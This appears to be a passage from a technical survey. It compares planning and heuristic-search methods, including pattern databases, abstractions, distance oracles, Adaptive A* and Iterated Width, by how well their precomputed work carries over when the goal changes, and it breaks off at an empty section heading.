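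Korf had to use the largest of the three tables' estimates, because every twist moves both corners and edges. In *Additive Pattern Database Heuristics*, Felner, Korf and Hanan (2004) show how to add the estimates for sliding-tile puzzles instead. They divide the tiles into separate groups, and each group's table counts only the moves of its own tiles, whereas Culberson and Schaeffer's tables also counted moves of other tiles. Each move shifts one tile, so the sum counts no move twice. For the 15-Puzzle, the tables for a group of seven tiles and a group of eight took up 577 megabytes. The average search generated 36,710 nodes and took 28 milliseconds, compared with 401 million nodes and 53 seconds using the Manhattan distance. With four groups of six tiles and 244 megabytes of tables, they also solved ten 24-Puzzle test problems, which took between 24 minutes and 44 days each.

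The Manhattan distance is itself a set of additive databases with one tile per group. Unlike larger databases, it comes from a formula, like the straight-line distance on a road map, so a new goal requires no preparation. Nobody has such a formula for eight interacting tiles, and a table for every pair of positions in one of Culberson and Schaeffer's databases would need about 2.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> entries.

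Korf points out, as do Felner and colleagues, that one database serves many problems as long as they share a goal. For a new goal, the program has to repeat the whole backward search, unless a symmetry of the puzzle maps one goal onto the other. Changing the goal then takes as much effort as the original preparation, so a pattern database is not computationally separable from its goal. Rebuilding matters less when the search is long. Korf's three tables took about an hour to build, and an average cube took almost six days to solve at 700,000 nodes per second, so building new tables for each cube would have added less than 1% to the solving time. On the 15-Puzzle with additive databases, even a one-minute rebuild would take as long as solving two thousand problems.

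### Memory against search

Korf also proposed a rule for how much a table of a given size is worth. Let $n$ be the number of states, $m$ the number of table entries, $b$ the average number of new states that follow from each state, and $t$ the number of nodes that IDA\* generates. There are at most about $b^d$ states within $d$ moves of the goal, so the typical solution length is roughly $\log_b n$. By the same argument, the average value in the table is roughly $\log_b m$. If the heuristic makes the search shallower by that many moves, then

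$$t \approx b^{\,\log_b n - \log_b m} = \frac{n}{m}.$$

Doubling the memory should therefore halve the number of nodes generated. For Rubik's Cube, the formula predicts about 250 billion nodes, and Korf's ten searches generated 353 billion on average. Luck accounts for some of this agreement, because two errors partly cancel. The estimated average for the corner table is about seven moves, but the real average is 8.8. The search also encounters states with low heuristic values more often than a random sample would.

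In *Korf's Conjecture and the Future of Abstraction-based Heuristics*, Holte reviews a later version of the conjecture in which Korf replaced $m$ with $M = m/(1+\log_b m)$. For four Rubik's Cube databases with 15 million to 511 million entries, the product $M \cdot t$ varied by only about 13%. In *Recent Results from Analyzing the Performance of Heuristic Search*, Breyer and Korf (2008) applied a related model to the 15-Puzzle and extended it to additive databases.

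The simple form of the conjecture implies a price for changing the goal. Suppose that computing a table entry takes as long as generating a node, and that $k$ problems share each goal. The total work per goal is then

$$m + k\,\frac{n}{m},$$

which is smallest when $m = \sqrt{kn}$. At that point the program spends half its work on the table and half on searching. The work per problem is $2\sqrt{n/k}$, so if a hundred problems share each goal, each takes a tenth of the work that it would if every problem had its own goal. For Rubik's Cube with a new goal each time, the best table would have 6.6 billion entries, nearly forty times as many as Korf's three tables together.

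Holte doubts that abstraction heuristics can keep up with larger problems. If adding a disk or a row of tiles multiplies $n$, then $m$ or $t$ must grow in proportion, and this exponential growth soon exceeds any computer's capacity. Additive databases may do better, since their speed-ups multiply under favourable assumptions. A database's size is also an unreliable measure of its usefulness. Holte, Felner and colleagues found in *Maximizing over multiple pattern databases speeds up heuristic search* that several small databases always led to fewer nodes than one large database of the same total size. Some entries are useless because they describe situations that cannot occur. In one abstraction of a block-stacking task, only 89,400 of 1,310,720 entries were for reachable states.

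Holte's other example, the Towers of Hanoi, involves the goal directly. A player moves disks between three pegs. With five disks, an abstraction that records only the number of disks on each peg has 21 states. If the goal is to have all the disks on peg 1, the abstract distance depends only on how many are already there, so a six-state version that records only that number gives the same estimates. It is therefore hard to say whether $m$ is 21 or 6. But the six-state version works only because the goal is on peg 1. If the goal moves to peg 2, the six-state version cannot distinguish five disks on peg 2 from five on peg 3. It gives an estimate of 0 for the latter, while the 21-state version would give 5 after a new backward search.

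### Choosing an abstraction for one goal

Culberson and Schaeffer picked their tiles by studying the puzzle. A domain-independent planner has to choose its patterns automatically, and the usual methods use the goal from the start. Haslum and colleagues begin with one pattern for each variable in the goal, because a pattern without any goal variable is "always redundant". Their program then tests larger patterns, each made by adding a variable to an existing one. It samples states by taking random walks from the initial state and counts those for which the larger pattern would raise the estimate. It adds the best candidate to the collection and repeats until memory runs out or the gain becomes too small.

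For the goal "package at A", this method starts with the package and can then add the truck, because loading and unloading depend on it. The resulting table gives the exact distance for each of the twelve states. The goal "package at B" leads to the same pattern. For "truck at C", the method starts with the truck and never adds the package, because no drive depends on it. A planner could reuse its choice of pattern when switching between the two delivery goals, but would have to choose again when switching to "truck at C".

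Choosing the pattern can take longer than the search. In Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes to storage positions. On one Sokoban problem, Haslum and colleagues' planner spent more than 99% of its time constructing databases. On a harder problem, with about three million nodes to search, construction still took 44% of the time.

Pattern databases ignore some variables completely. Merge-and-shrink, which Helmert, Haslum and Hoffmann applied to planning in 2007, can retain some information about all of them. It starts with a small state space for each variable and repeatedly merges two of them into one that tracks both. If the result would be too large, it shrinks the state spaces by combining states. Merging produces the same state space for any goal, but many shrinking rules combine states because they are equally far from one particular goal.

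In the truck task, merging the two variables gives all twelve states. Their distances to "package at A" take only seven values, 0 to 6, so the planner can combine the states into seven groups without losing accuracy for that goal. The group at distance 4 contains three states: the package at B with the truck at A, the package at B with the truck at C, and both at C. For the goal "package at B", the first two are goal states, but the third is three actions away. If the planner keeps the groups and recomputes the distances for this new goal, it estimates a distance of 2 from the initial state, whereas with all twelve states it would get the correct distance of 5. Recomputing distances is therefore not enough, because the groups combine states that are at different distances from the new goal.

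Cartesian abstraction, in the form Seipp and Helmert introduced in 2013, starts with a single abstract state and splits it where finer distinctions are needed. Each abstract state lists the permitted values for each variable, such as "truck anywhere, package at B or C". The planner finds an optimal plan for the abstract task and tries it in the real one. If the plan fails, the planner splits an abstract state so that the same failure cannot recur, and then tries again. This process is called counterexample-guided refinement.

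With "package at A" as the goal, the empty plan fails first, so the planner separates "package at A" from the other positions. The next plan is to unload at A, which fails because the package is not in the truck, so the planner separates "package in the truck" as well. A plan such as "load at C, unload at A" then fails because the truck is still at A, and the truck's location matters for the first time. With "truck at C" as the goal, two splits of the truck's location produce a working plan, and the planner never splits the package's position. Old splits still form a valid abstraction after the goal changes, but they may not make the distinctions the new goal needs.

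Planners often use many abstractions at once and want to add up their estimates even when the same action matters to several of them. Cost partitioning allows this by dividing the cost of each action among the abstractions, so that the shares never exceed the original cost. Saturated cost partitioning processes the abstractions in order. It calculates the distances $h$ in one abstraction, reserves only as much of each action's cost as those distances require, and leaves the rest for later abstractions. For an action $a$ that leads from abstract state $s$ to $s'$, the reserved cost is

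$$\max\Big(0,\; \max_{s \xrightarrow{a} s'} \big[h(s) - h(s')\big]\Big).$$

In the package-only table for "package at A", loading at B or C and unloading at A each reduce the distance by 1, so the table uses the full cost of these three actions and leaves the full cost of the others to other abstractions. For "package at B", the three actions are loading at A or C and unloading at B. Changing the goal changes both the distances and the division of costs, and a good order of abstractions for one goal may be poor for another.

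Potential heuristics do not store a table of abstract states. They assign a number, or potential, to each value of each variable and add up the numbers for the current state:

$$h(s) = \sum_{v \in V} P\big(v, s(v)\big).$$

The planner finds the potentials by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The program can, for instance, maximise the estimate for the initial state, subject to the constraints that no action reduces $h$ by more than its cost and that $h is not above zero in any goal state. Together these constraints make the heuristic admissible. For "package at A", one optimal solution gives the package the four values from the pattern database and the truck zero everywhere. For "truck at C", the package gets zero everywhere and the truck gets 2, 1 and 0. The constraints for the ten actions are the same for both goals, so the planner can keep most of the linear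 program when the goal changes, but it has to solve the program again and replace the potentials.

### Preparation in current planners

Competition tasks show how much this preparation helps. Each task has one goal and the planner starts from nothing, so the time limit includes the goal-specific work. In *Interleaving Search and Heuristic Improvement*, Franco and Torralba (2019) compared several planners that guarantee optimal plans on 1,827 tasks from earlier competitions, with 30 minutes for each task. Scorpion, Seipp's planner, uses saturated cost partitioning over several kinds of abstraction.

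| Planner | Preparation before the main search | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion | About 200 seconds | 1,191 |
| Complementary2 (pattern databases) | Up to 900 seconds | 1,145 |
| Gamer, interleaved | 10 seconds, then alternates with search | 1,106 |
| Cartesian abstraction, refined during search | None | 955 |
| LM-cut | None | 894 |

The planners with the most preparation solved the most tasks, but they were slow to start. Franco and Torralba measured the effect of preparation time with Gamer, which builds a single large pattern database. Gamer starts with a pattern of all the goal variables and adds related variables as long as the estimates improve. It solved 980 tasks with 10 seconds of preparation, 1,048 with 100 seconds, and 1,097 with 900 seconds. With 1,200 seconds it solved only 1,072, because too little time remained for the search. Most of the benefit for a new goal therefore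 came from the first few seconds. An interleaved version spends 10 seconds on the database and 10 seconds on the search, then keeps doubling both. It solved slightly more tasks than any version with a fixed division of the time, and it didn't require anyone to choose the preparation time in advance.

Abstraction remained competitive in 2023. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, report that the 2023 version of Scorpion came second among optimal planners, solving 74 tasks. The winner, Ragnarok, solved 77 by running several kinds of planner. Blind search, which needs no preparation for a goal, solved 50, and the LM-cut baseline solved 34. LM-cut scored low partly because it solved none of the Rubik's Cube tasks, which used a PDDL feature that many planners did not support. Taitler and colleagues also warn against treating the ranking as a measure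 of the state of the art, because seven domains cannot represent all planning tasks.

Researchers are still developing these methods. The programme of ICAPS (2026), the main planning conference, included papers on saturated cost partitioning and on Cartesian abstraction for tasks with numbers. A paper by Corrêa, Dold and Helmert that treats potential heuristics as polynomials was a runner-up for best paper.

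### Computing only the entries a search needs

A single search uses only about 1% of the entries in a pattern database, according to Holte. A program whose goal keeps changing can therefore save most of the work by computing distances on demand, as hierarchical heuristic search does. To estimate a state's distance to the goal, the program translates the state into the abstract task and searches there for a shortest path to the abstract goal. A coarser abstraction can guide that search, and so on up to a level small enough for blind search.

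A 1984 theorem by Valtorta seemed to rule this out. Holte, Perez and colleagues explain in *Hierarchical A\** that the theorem applies to a large class of abstractions known as embeddings. With estimates computed from embeddings, A\* has to expand every state that blind search would, so the abstract searches are wasted effort. Abstractions that merge many states into one can avoid this problem, as long as the program stores its results instead of repeating the same abstract searches.

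*Hierarchical Heuristic Search Revisited* (Holte, Grajkowski and Tanner, 2005) combined the idea with IDA\*. The resulting program, Hierarchical IDA\*, solved single problems up to two orders of magnitude faster than a full high-performance database could be built. Building the database may therefore save time overall only if dozens of problems share the same goal. Storing the results of Hierarchical IDA\* also takes about a tenth of the memory of a full table. The saving is smaller than the 1% figure suggests because a complete table needs less memory per entry than a scattered set of entries.

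Hierarchical IDA\* still searches many abstract states repeatedly. In 2010, Larsen, Burns and colleagues, in *Searching Without a Heuristic*, introduced Switchback, which avoids this by reversing the direction of search at each level:

1. At the base level, search forward from the start with A\*.
2. To estimate a state's distance to the goal, look up its abstract version at level 1, where the search runs backward from the abstract goal.
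3. If that search has not reached the abstract state yet, resume it until it does. The path cost from the abstract goal is the estimate.
4. Guide the backward search at level 1 with a forward search at level 2, and continue alternating up to the top level.

Each abstract search starts from a fixed point, so the distances it has already computed are correct and the level below can use them. No level expands a state more than once.

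Larsen and colleagues compared average solving times, in seconds, on three puzzles. In the "glued" 15-Puzzle, one tile cannot move, which makes the Manhattan distance less accurate. In the pancake puzzle, a player sorts a stack by flipping its top part. A\* used the Manhattan distance on the tile puzzles and no heuristic on the pancake puzzle.

| Puzzle | Switchback | Hierarchical IDA\* | Hierarchical A\* | A\* |
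|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glued 15-Puzzle | 5.5 | 20.9 | 137.7 | 71.3 |
| 14 pancakes | 22.5 | 89.3 | 167.8 | Ran out of memory |
| 15-Puzzle | 83.0 | 194.4 | 831.4 | 30.6 |

On the ordinary 15-Puzzle, plain A\* with the Manhattan distance outperforms Switchback and needs no stored distances for any goal. Once Felner and colleagues' additive databases have been built, searching with them is thousands of times faster than Switchback, taking 28 milliseconds per problem on a much older computer. Switchback is the better choice when a problem has no simple distance formula like Manhattan distance and its goal changes too often for building a database to be worthwhile.

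Switchback can also reuse some of its search results when the goal changes. The forward searches at the even levels measure distances from the start, so they remain valid if the start stays the same. The backward searches at the odd levels start from the old goal, so the program has to discard them, including the one at level 1, which has the largest abstract state space. Hierarchical IDA\* searches toward the goal at every level, so it can keep its stored distances when the start changes but loses them all when the goal changes.

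Hierarchical search still needs a way to choose its abstractions. In the tile experiments, Larsen and colleagues sorted the tiles for each problem by distance from their goal positions, ignored the seven closest at level 1, and ignored one more at each higher level. A new goal changes the order, but sorting fifteen tiles takes almost no time. Franco and Torralba note that general planners have no comparably simple rule. These planners usually have to search through possible abstractions or ways of dividing costs, and computing distances on demand was meant to avoid such slow preparation.

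## Distance tables and exploration that do not depend on the goal

Switchback loses its largest abstract search when the goal changes. A planner can avoid this loss by measuring distances from states chosen without using the goal, translating one goal into another, correcting its old estimates, or exploring in an order that does not depend on the goal. Each approach works very well on some problems but relies on a property that many planning tasks lack.

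### Distances to a few fixed states

True-distance heuristics store a small part of the table of distances between all pairs of states. In the simplest, the differential heuristic, the program picks a few states as pivots and stores the exact distance from every state to each pivot. Several groups invented it independently, according to *The Compressed Differential Heuristic* (Goldenberg, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2011).

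The heuristic follows from the triangle inequality. Let $d(s,t)$ be the cost of a cheapest path from $s$ to $t$, and suppose that every action has a reverse action of the same cost, so that $d(s,t) = d(t,s)$. A trip from $s$ to a pivot $p$ by way of $t$ costs at least as much as the cheapest trip, and so does a trip from $t$ to $p$ by way of $s$:

$$d(s,p) \le d(s,t) + d(t,p), \qquad d(t,p) \le d(s,t) + d(s,p).$$

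Together these give $d(s,t) \ge |d(s,p) - d(t,p)|$. Every pivot provides such a lower bound, and the largest of them is an admissible heuristic:

$$h(s,t) = \max_{p \in P} \big|\,d(s,p) - d(t,p)\,\big|.$$

The target $t$ is an argument here, as it is in straight-line distance on a road map. For a new target, the program reads one stored number per pivot.

Every action in the truck task has a reverse, so the method applies. The two pivots in this example are the initial state, with the truck at A and the package at C, and the state with the truck at C and the package at A. The table gives the distances from four of the twelve states.

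| Truck | Package | To the first pivot | To the second pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 6 | 2 |
| A | B | 6 | 6 |
| C | B | 6 | 6 |
| C | C | 2 | 6 |

From the first row to the second, the pivots give lower bounds of 0 and 4, and the true distance is 4. From the second row to the third, both give 0, although the truck has to make two drives. A pivot is useful when the target lies roughly between the pivot and the current state, or when the current state lies roughly between the pivot and the target. If some actions can't be reversed, each inequality works in only one direction, and the program needs separate tables for distances to and from each pivot.

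On maps, a few pivots provide most of the benefit of a full table of all-pairs distances. *Memory-Based Heuristics for Explicit State Spaces* (Sturtevant, Felner and colleagues, 2009) reported that true-distance heuristics did this with less than 1% of the memory, and made searches 6 to 14 times faster than traditional heuristics did. One map of small rooms in *Abstraction-Based Heuristics with True Distance Computations* (Felner, Barer and colleagues) has 206,720 states, so an all-pairs table for it would have 21 billion entries.

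| Heuristic | Stored distances | Average estimate at the start | States expanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid distance, ignoring walls | None | 307 | 21,686 |
| 10 pivots | 2 million | 370 | 3,440 |
| 125 pivots | 26 million | 382 | 760 |
| All pairs | 21 billion | 385 | About 385 |

Both the start and the target varied from problem to problem, so these gains already include the effect of changing the goal. Lookups take some time. On a set of mazes, ten pivots cut expanded states by a factor of 11 but running time by a factor of only 6.8.

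Goldenberg and colleagues reduce the memory further by storing each state's distances to only some of the pivots. The program must then do a little work for each goal, because some of the target's distances may be missing. In their example, the current state is 3 steps from a pivot, and the target's distance to that pivot is missing, so the program searches outward from the target. A state 1 step away has a stored distance of 13, so the missing distance is between 12 and 14. A state 2 steps away has a stored distance of 15, which raises the lower limit to 13. The program therefore estimates the distance from the current state to the target as 13 − 3 = 10, while the full table would give 11. On one game map, this extra search increased the number of expanded states by 1.5% to 10%, depending on the available memory.

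The differential heuristic stores at least one number for each state and pivot, so the program must be able to list every state. This is feasible for a map with 200,000 states. But a planning task with a hundred two-valued variables has about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> states, and a single pivot would need that many numbers.

The method can work poorly even on small puzzles. Felner and colleagues tested it on the 8-puzzle, which has 181,440 reachable states, with random starts and targets. Using the Manhattan distance alone generated 3,000 nodes per search, and adding ten pivots reduced this only to 2,570. Two hundred pivots reduced it to 833, but storing their distances takes 36 million numbers, two hundred times as many as a complete table of distances to one target. Paths on a map are long compared with the number of states, so the distance between two states is often much greater than their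 distance from the line between a pivot and the target. In a puzzle, the number of states grows exponentially with distance, and most of them are about equally far from any given pivot.

Partial goals add another difficulty because the program has to take the smallest estimate over all the states that match the goal. If a task has fifty two-valued variables and the goal fixes five of them, the goal matches 2<sup>45</sup> states, or about 35 trillion.

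### Trading accuracy for memory

The differential heuristic comes with no guarantee about how far its estimates fall short. Distance oracles, which Thorup and Zwick introduced in 2001, do have one. An oracle is a data structure that returns an approximate distance between any two vertices of a graph. For undirected graphs, the version with a maximum error factor of 3 works like this:

1. Pick about $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ vertices at random as pivots.
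2. For every vertex $u$, store its distance to each pivot, the identity of its nearest pivot $p(u)$, and its distance to every vertex that is closer than $p(u)$.
3. To answer a query about $u$ and $v$, return the exact distance if $u$'s list contains it. Otherwise return $d(u,p(u)) + d(p(u),v)$.

If $v$ is missing from $u$'s list, then $d(u,p(u)) \le d(u,v)$. By the triangle inequality, $d(p(u),v) \le 2\,d(u,v)$, so the sum $d(u,p(u)) + d(p(u),v)$ is at most $3\,d(u,v)$.

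With more layers of pivots, the error factor is $2k-1$ and the memory is roughly $n^{1+1/k}$, for any whole number $k$. For a million vertices, leaving out smaller factors, exact distances need 10<sup>12</sup> entries, a factor of 3 needs 10<sup>9</sup>, and a factor of 5 needs 10<sup>8</sup>. The answers are never too low, so a planner has to divide them by $2k-1$ to get an admissible heuristic. With a factor of 3, two states 300 steps apart might then get an estimate of 100. This is a much weaker guide than ten pivots usually give on a map, but the guarantee holds for every pair of states.

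Researchers are still improving this trade-off. Chechik, Lifshitz and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the levels*, achieve an error factor of $\tfrac{6}{5}k + 7$ for sparse graphs, with about the same memory but slower queries. That is lower than $2k-1$ only for $k$ above 10, where both factors are about 20 or more, so the result matters more to the theory of graph algorithms than to search heuristics. Such savings are impossible in general for directed graphs, and a planning task in which trucks burn fuel has a directed state space. Thorup and Zwick proved that an oracle for directed graphs with any finite error factor needs on the order of $n^2$ bits, as Bilò, Chechik and colleagues (2023) explain in *Improved Approximate Distance Oracles*.

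The textbook algorithms take on the order of $n^3$ steps to compute all exact distances, and for decades theorists assumed that no algorithm could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted this hypothesis in October with an algorithm that takes $O(n^{2.9995})$ steps. Claude, an AI model, discovered the algorithm, and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) soon followed with a simpler version that has weaker exponents. The result does not help planners. At a million vertices, the better exponent reduces the number of steps by 0.7%, ignoring constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. In a task with $v$ two-valued variables, $n$ is $2^v$, so the number of steps falls from $8^v$ to about $7.997^v$, and writing down the answers alone takes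 $4^v$.

The refutation weakens some of the evidence that distance oracles cannot improve much. *Stronger 3-SUM Lower Bounds for Approximate Distance Oracles via Additive Combinatorics* (Abboud, Bringmann and Fischer, 2022) showed that, under the 3SUM hypothesis, an oracle with fast queries and error factor $k$ needs preprocessing time of about $m^{1+1/k}$ on sparse graphs with $m$ edges. The same October paper refuted that hypothesis, so the proof no longer supports the bound, although nobody has built an oracle that beats it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also point to a bound on oracles for changing graphs that now needs new evidence at its strongest setting. The refutation does not affect the memory bounds, because the one for directed graphs is unconditional and the one for undirected graphs depends on a conjecture about short cycles that is unrelated to 3SUM.

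### Relabelling the goal

Rubik's Cube has far too many states to list, yet one set of tables works for every fully specified target. A smaller puzzle shows why. Three letters stand in a row, and a move swaps the first two or the last two. To get from BCA to CAB, we can rename C to 1, A to 2 and B to 3, so that the target reads 123 and the start reads 312. Swapping the first two and then the last two sorts 312, and the same moves turn BCA into CBA and then CAB. Any target can be renamed to 123 in this way, so a table of distances to 123 is enough for all six targets.

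For the cube, identify each state with the rearrangement that leads to it from the solved cube $e$, and let $ab$ mean "first $a$, then $b$". A sequence of twists $w$ leads from $s$ to $t$ exactly when $sw = t$. Multiplying both sides by $t^{-1}$, the rearrangement that undoes $t$, gives

$$t^{-1}s\,w = e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d(s,t) = d(t^{-1}s,\, e).$$

The same twists that lead from $s$ to $t$ also solve the cube $t^{-1}s$, which is $s$ with its stickers repainted so that $t$ looks solved. A program can relabel the twenty movable pieces once, look up distances in Korf's three tables as usual, and return the plan it finds. Changing the goal this way takes almost no computation, while rebuilding the tables would take about an hour.

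This works because a twist moves whatever pieces are in the affected positions, and all 18 twists are available in every state. The moves therefore connect every state to its neighbours in the same way, apart from the names of the pieces. The same method almost works for the 15-Puzzle. A program can rename the tiles but not the empty square, because its position determines which moves are possible. Rotating and reflecting the board reduces the sixteen possible positions of the empty square to three types: corner, edge and centre. One set of tables for each type would cover every fully specified target.

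In the truck task, the initial state allows one action, driving to B. When the truck and the package are both at C, two actions are possible, driving and loading, so no renaming that preserves the task's structure can turn one state into the other. The only useful renaming swaps A and C, which leaves the roads unchanged. With that swap, a table for "package at A" also works for "package at C", but not for "package at B", because B has two neighbours instead of one. An ordinary delivery network with different distances and one-way streets may have no such renaming.

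Construction tasks are in between. Ten numbered blocks can form 58,941,091 different arrangements of stacks on a table. If the blocks differ only in their numbers, renaming them reduces these to 42 types, one for each possible set of stack heights, so 42 tables would cover all the complete arrangements. One table could not cover them all, because only the top block of a single tower can move, while ten separate blocks can all move. If some blocks are too heavy to lift or too weak to support others, there are more types.

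Partial goals are difficult to handle even on the cube, because a goal that specifies only one face matches many complete states, and the solved-cube tables give a separate distance estimate for each.

### Correcting old estimates

A program that has no pivots and no symmetry may still have good estimates for the previous goal. Adaptive A\* improves its estimates from one search to the next and corrects them when the goal moves. Sun, Koenig and Yeoh (2008), in *Generalized Adaptive A\**, describe both steps. After a search that found a path of cost $C$, the program replaces the estimate of every expanded state $s$ by $C - g(s)$, where $g(s)$ is the cost of reaching $s$ from the start. This is safe because a path through $s$ cannot cost less than $C$. When the goal changes from $t$ to $t'$, the program sets

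$$h'(s) = \max\big(H(s,t'),\; h(s) - h(t')\big).$$

$H$ is a simple distance formula that works for any pair of states, such as the Manhattan distance.

The corrected estimate is admissible if the old one was consistent, which means that $h(t) = 0$ and that no action reduces $h$ by more than the action's cost. Consider a cheapest path from $s$ to the new goal $t'$. Along this path, $h$ falls from $h(s)$ to $h(t')$, and the total fall is at most the cost of the path:

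$$h(s) - h(t') \le d(s,t').$$

$H(s,t')$ is also a lower bound, and so is the larger of the two. Admissible old estimates would not be enough, because if $h$ were exact at $s$ but 0 at $t'$, the formula would return the distance from $s$ to the old goal, which can exceed the distance to the new one.

The correction subtracts the same amount, $h(t')$, from every state's estimate, so the old estimates become less useful as the goal moves away. If the old estimates were exact, the second term is $d(s,t) - d(t',t)$, which is the differential heuristic with the old goal as its only pivot. Suppose the agent is at position 0 in a corridor and the old goal is at position 10. If the goal moves to 8, the term is 10 − 2 = 8, which is exact. If it moves to 12, the term is again 8, although the true distance is 12. If it moves to 20, the term is 0, and only $H$ is useful. With reversible actions, the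 shortfall is at most twice the distance between the two goals.

For a partial goal, the program has to subtract the largest $h$ of any state that matches the goal. In the truck task, the exact distances to "package at A" are 4, 3 and 4 for the three states with the package at B. So after a switch to "package at B", the estimate for the initial state is 6 − 4 = 2, but the true distance is 5. In a larger task, finding the largest value could require a search.

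Changing the goal takes hardly any work up front, because the program keeps a running total of the corrections and applies it to a state only when a later search needs that state. Sun and colleagues tested this method on 100 mazes of 300 × 300 cells. An agent chased a target, and the program searched again whenever the target left the planned path. The table gives the average time per search, in microseconds, when the maze changed very little. The first three methods searched backward from the target, which was faster than searching forward.

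| Method | Stationary target | Moving target |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized Adaptive A\* | 1,035 | 838 |
| Breadth-first search | 1,510 | 1,474 |
| A\* | 1,982 | 1,899 |
| D\* Lite | 397 | 57,704 |

D\* Lite is the clearest example of efficiency that depends on one goal. It repairs its previous search tree instead of starting again, and the root of that tree is the target. With a stationary target it was the fastest of the four methods, but with a moving target it took about thirty times as long as A\*, which reused nothing. Adaptive A\* was slower than D\* Lite when the target was stationary, but it kept its advantage over A\* when the target moved. However, the target moved only one cell at a time. If it had jumped to the other side of the maze, most of the corrected estimates would have been no better than the Manhattan distance.

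### Exploring by novelty

The methods so far store distances or estimates. Iterated Width, which Lipovetzky and Geffner introduced in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* (2012), uses no heuristic at all. It explores states in an order that does not depend on the goal and uses the goal only to decide when to stop. Its basic procedure, IW($k$), is a breadth-first search with one extra rule:

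1. Start from the initial state and record every combination of up to $k$ facts that are true in it.
2. Generate new states in order of their number of actions from the start.
3. Discard a new state unless it makes some combination of up to $k$ facts true for the first time in the search.
4. Stop when a state satisfies the goal or no states are left.

The full algorithm runs IW(1), then IW(2), and so on until it finds a plan. With $n$ facts, IW(1) keeps at most $n$ states and IW(2) keeps on the order of $n^2$, however large the state space is.

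In the truck task, IW(1) keeps the initial state and the states after driving to B, driving to C and loading. It discards the state after the next drive to B, because "truck at B" and "package in truck" have both been true before, so it never delivers the package. IW(2) checks pairs of facts and solves the task, but with only two variables every new state is a new pair, so it discards only repeated states. With ten packages at C and a truck that can carry them all, there are 3 × 4<sup>10</sup> = 3,145,728 states but only 840 pairs of facts, so IW(2) keeps fewer than 840 states. It still finds a shortest plan for delivering any one of the packages.

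A goal's width determines how large $k$ must be. A goal has width at most $k$ if there is a chain of fact combinations, each with at most $k$ facts, that leads from the initial state to the goal. The first combination must be true in the initial state, every shortest plan for one combination must become a shortest plan for the next when a single action is added, and every shortest plan for the last combination must be a shortest plan for the goal. For "package 1 at A", the chain consists of the successive locations of the truck and the package, so the width is 2 regardless of how many other packages there are. IW($k$) always finds a shortest plan for a goal of width at most $k$, because each combination in the chain is new when the search first reaches it.

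Lipovetzky and Geffner split the goals of standard benchmark tasks into single facts, which gave 37,921 problems from 37 domains. IW(1) solved 37% of them and IW(2) solved another 51%. The full algorithm solved over 90%, about as many as greedy search with the additive heuristic and far more than ordinary breadth-first search. These are the best results so far for a planner that is almost independent of its goal. In the ten-package example, running IW(2) to the end and storing how it reached each state yields plans for all 43 facts, and switching between them requires only a lookup. Like HSPr's cost table, this record is valid for only one initial state.

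Most planning goals are conjunctions, and their width tends to grow with the number of facts they contain. Loading three packages requires a state with packages 1, 2 and 3 on the truck. By then, IW(2) has already generated states with each pair on board, so it discards this one. IW(3) would keep it but discard the state with four packages. As $k$ increases, the number of combinations of $k$ facts soon exceeds the number of states, and the pruning no longer reduces the search.

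Lipovetzky and Geffner therefore divided the goal into steps. Their planner SIW runs Iterated Width until one more goal fact is true while the earlier ones still hold, commits to the actions found, and starts again from the new state. It competed well with greedy search guided by a good heuristic. But the goal now determines where each run ends, and so where the next one begins. If all ten packages must go to B instead of A, the first run ends with one package at B instead of A, and every later run starts from a different state. A stored exploration from the initial state therefore helps only with the first delivery. Committing to one fact at a time also makes plans longer. In this example, SIW makes ten round trips and takes 60 actions, while loading all ten packages at once takes 24. In tasks with irreversible actions, an early commitment can make the rest of the goal unreachable.

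Later planners made the novelty test depend on the goal. In best-first width search, which Lipovetzky and Geffner published in 2017, a state counts as new if it contains a combination of facts that has not appeared in any earlier state with the same number of unachieved goal facts. The strongest versions also count progress along a relaxed plan for the goal. They outperformed the leading planners of the time, and in 2021 Singh, Lipovetzky and colleagues made them faster by estimating novelty from samples instead of checking every combination. Changing the goal changes how states are grouped, so a state that is new under one goal may not be new under another.

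Width-based search without a goal has done best in problems that don't specify one. In 2015, Lipovetzky, Ramírez and Geffner applied IW(1) to 54 Atari games, treating each of the 128 bytes of the console's memory as a variable. The search explored up to 32,768 new byte values and then picked the path with the highest score. It performed as well as UCT, then the leading planning method for these games. The search used the score only to choose among paths it had already found, so the same exploration could have been used with a different scoring rule.

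Another line of work tries to reuse the division of a task into steps rather than the exploration. Drexler, Seipp and Geffner (2021) wrote "sketches", short sets of rules that split every task in a domain into subproblems of small width. Under a rule for deliveries, picking up an undelivered package might count as progress, as might reducing the number of undelivered packages. Such rules depend on the goal only through the meaning of "undelivered", so they remain valid when the destinations change. They don't cover other types of goal, such as parking the truck at C, which would need its own rule. In 2022, the same researchers showed that a program can learn sketches from small example tasks.

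## What theory says can be saved when the goal changes

The methods in the last section reuse earlier work on some tasks and fail on others. Complexity theorists study whether any method could succeed on all tasks. Planning is hard even for a single goal. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them could be used to solve all the others in polynomial time. Hardly anyone expects such an algorithm to exist, although nobody has ruled it out.

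Planning is hard partly because plans can be extremely long. The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks has a short description, but its shortest plan has 1,048,575 moves. Restricting the actions doesn't help much. In *Complexity Results for Planning*, Bylander (1991) showed that the problem stays PSPACE-complete even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) are still studying the case of one precondition and one effect in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS<sup>1</sup><sub>1</sub>*. If actions can make facts true but never false, no plan needs to be long, and the problem becomes NP-complete, which is probably easier but still hard.

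These results apply to a planner that is given a task for the first time. When only the goal changes, the planner already has the actions and the starting situation, and it may have a plan for the old goal. It could also have prepared during any spare time.

### Preparing for every goal

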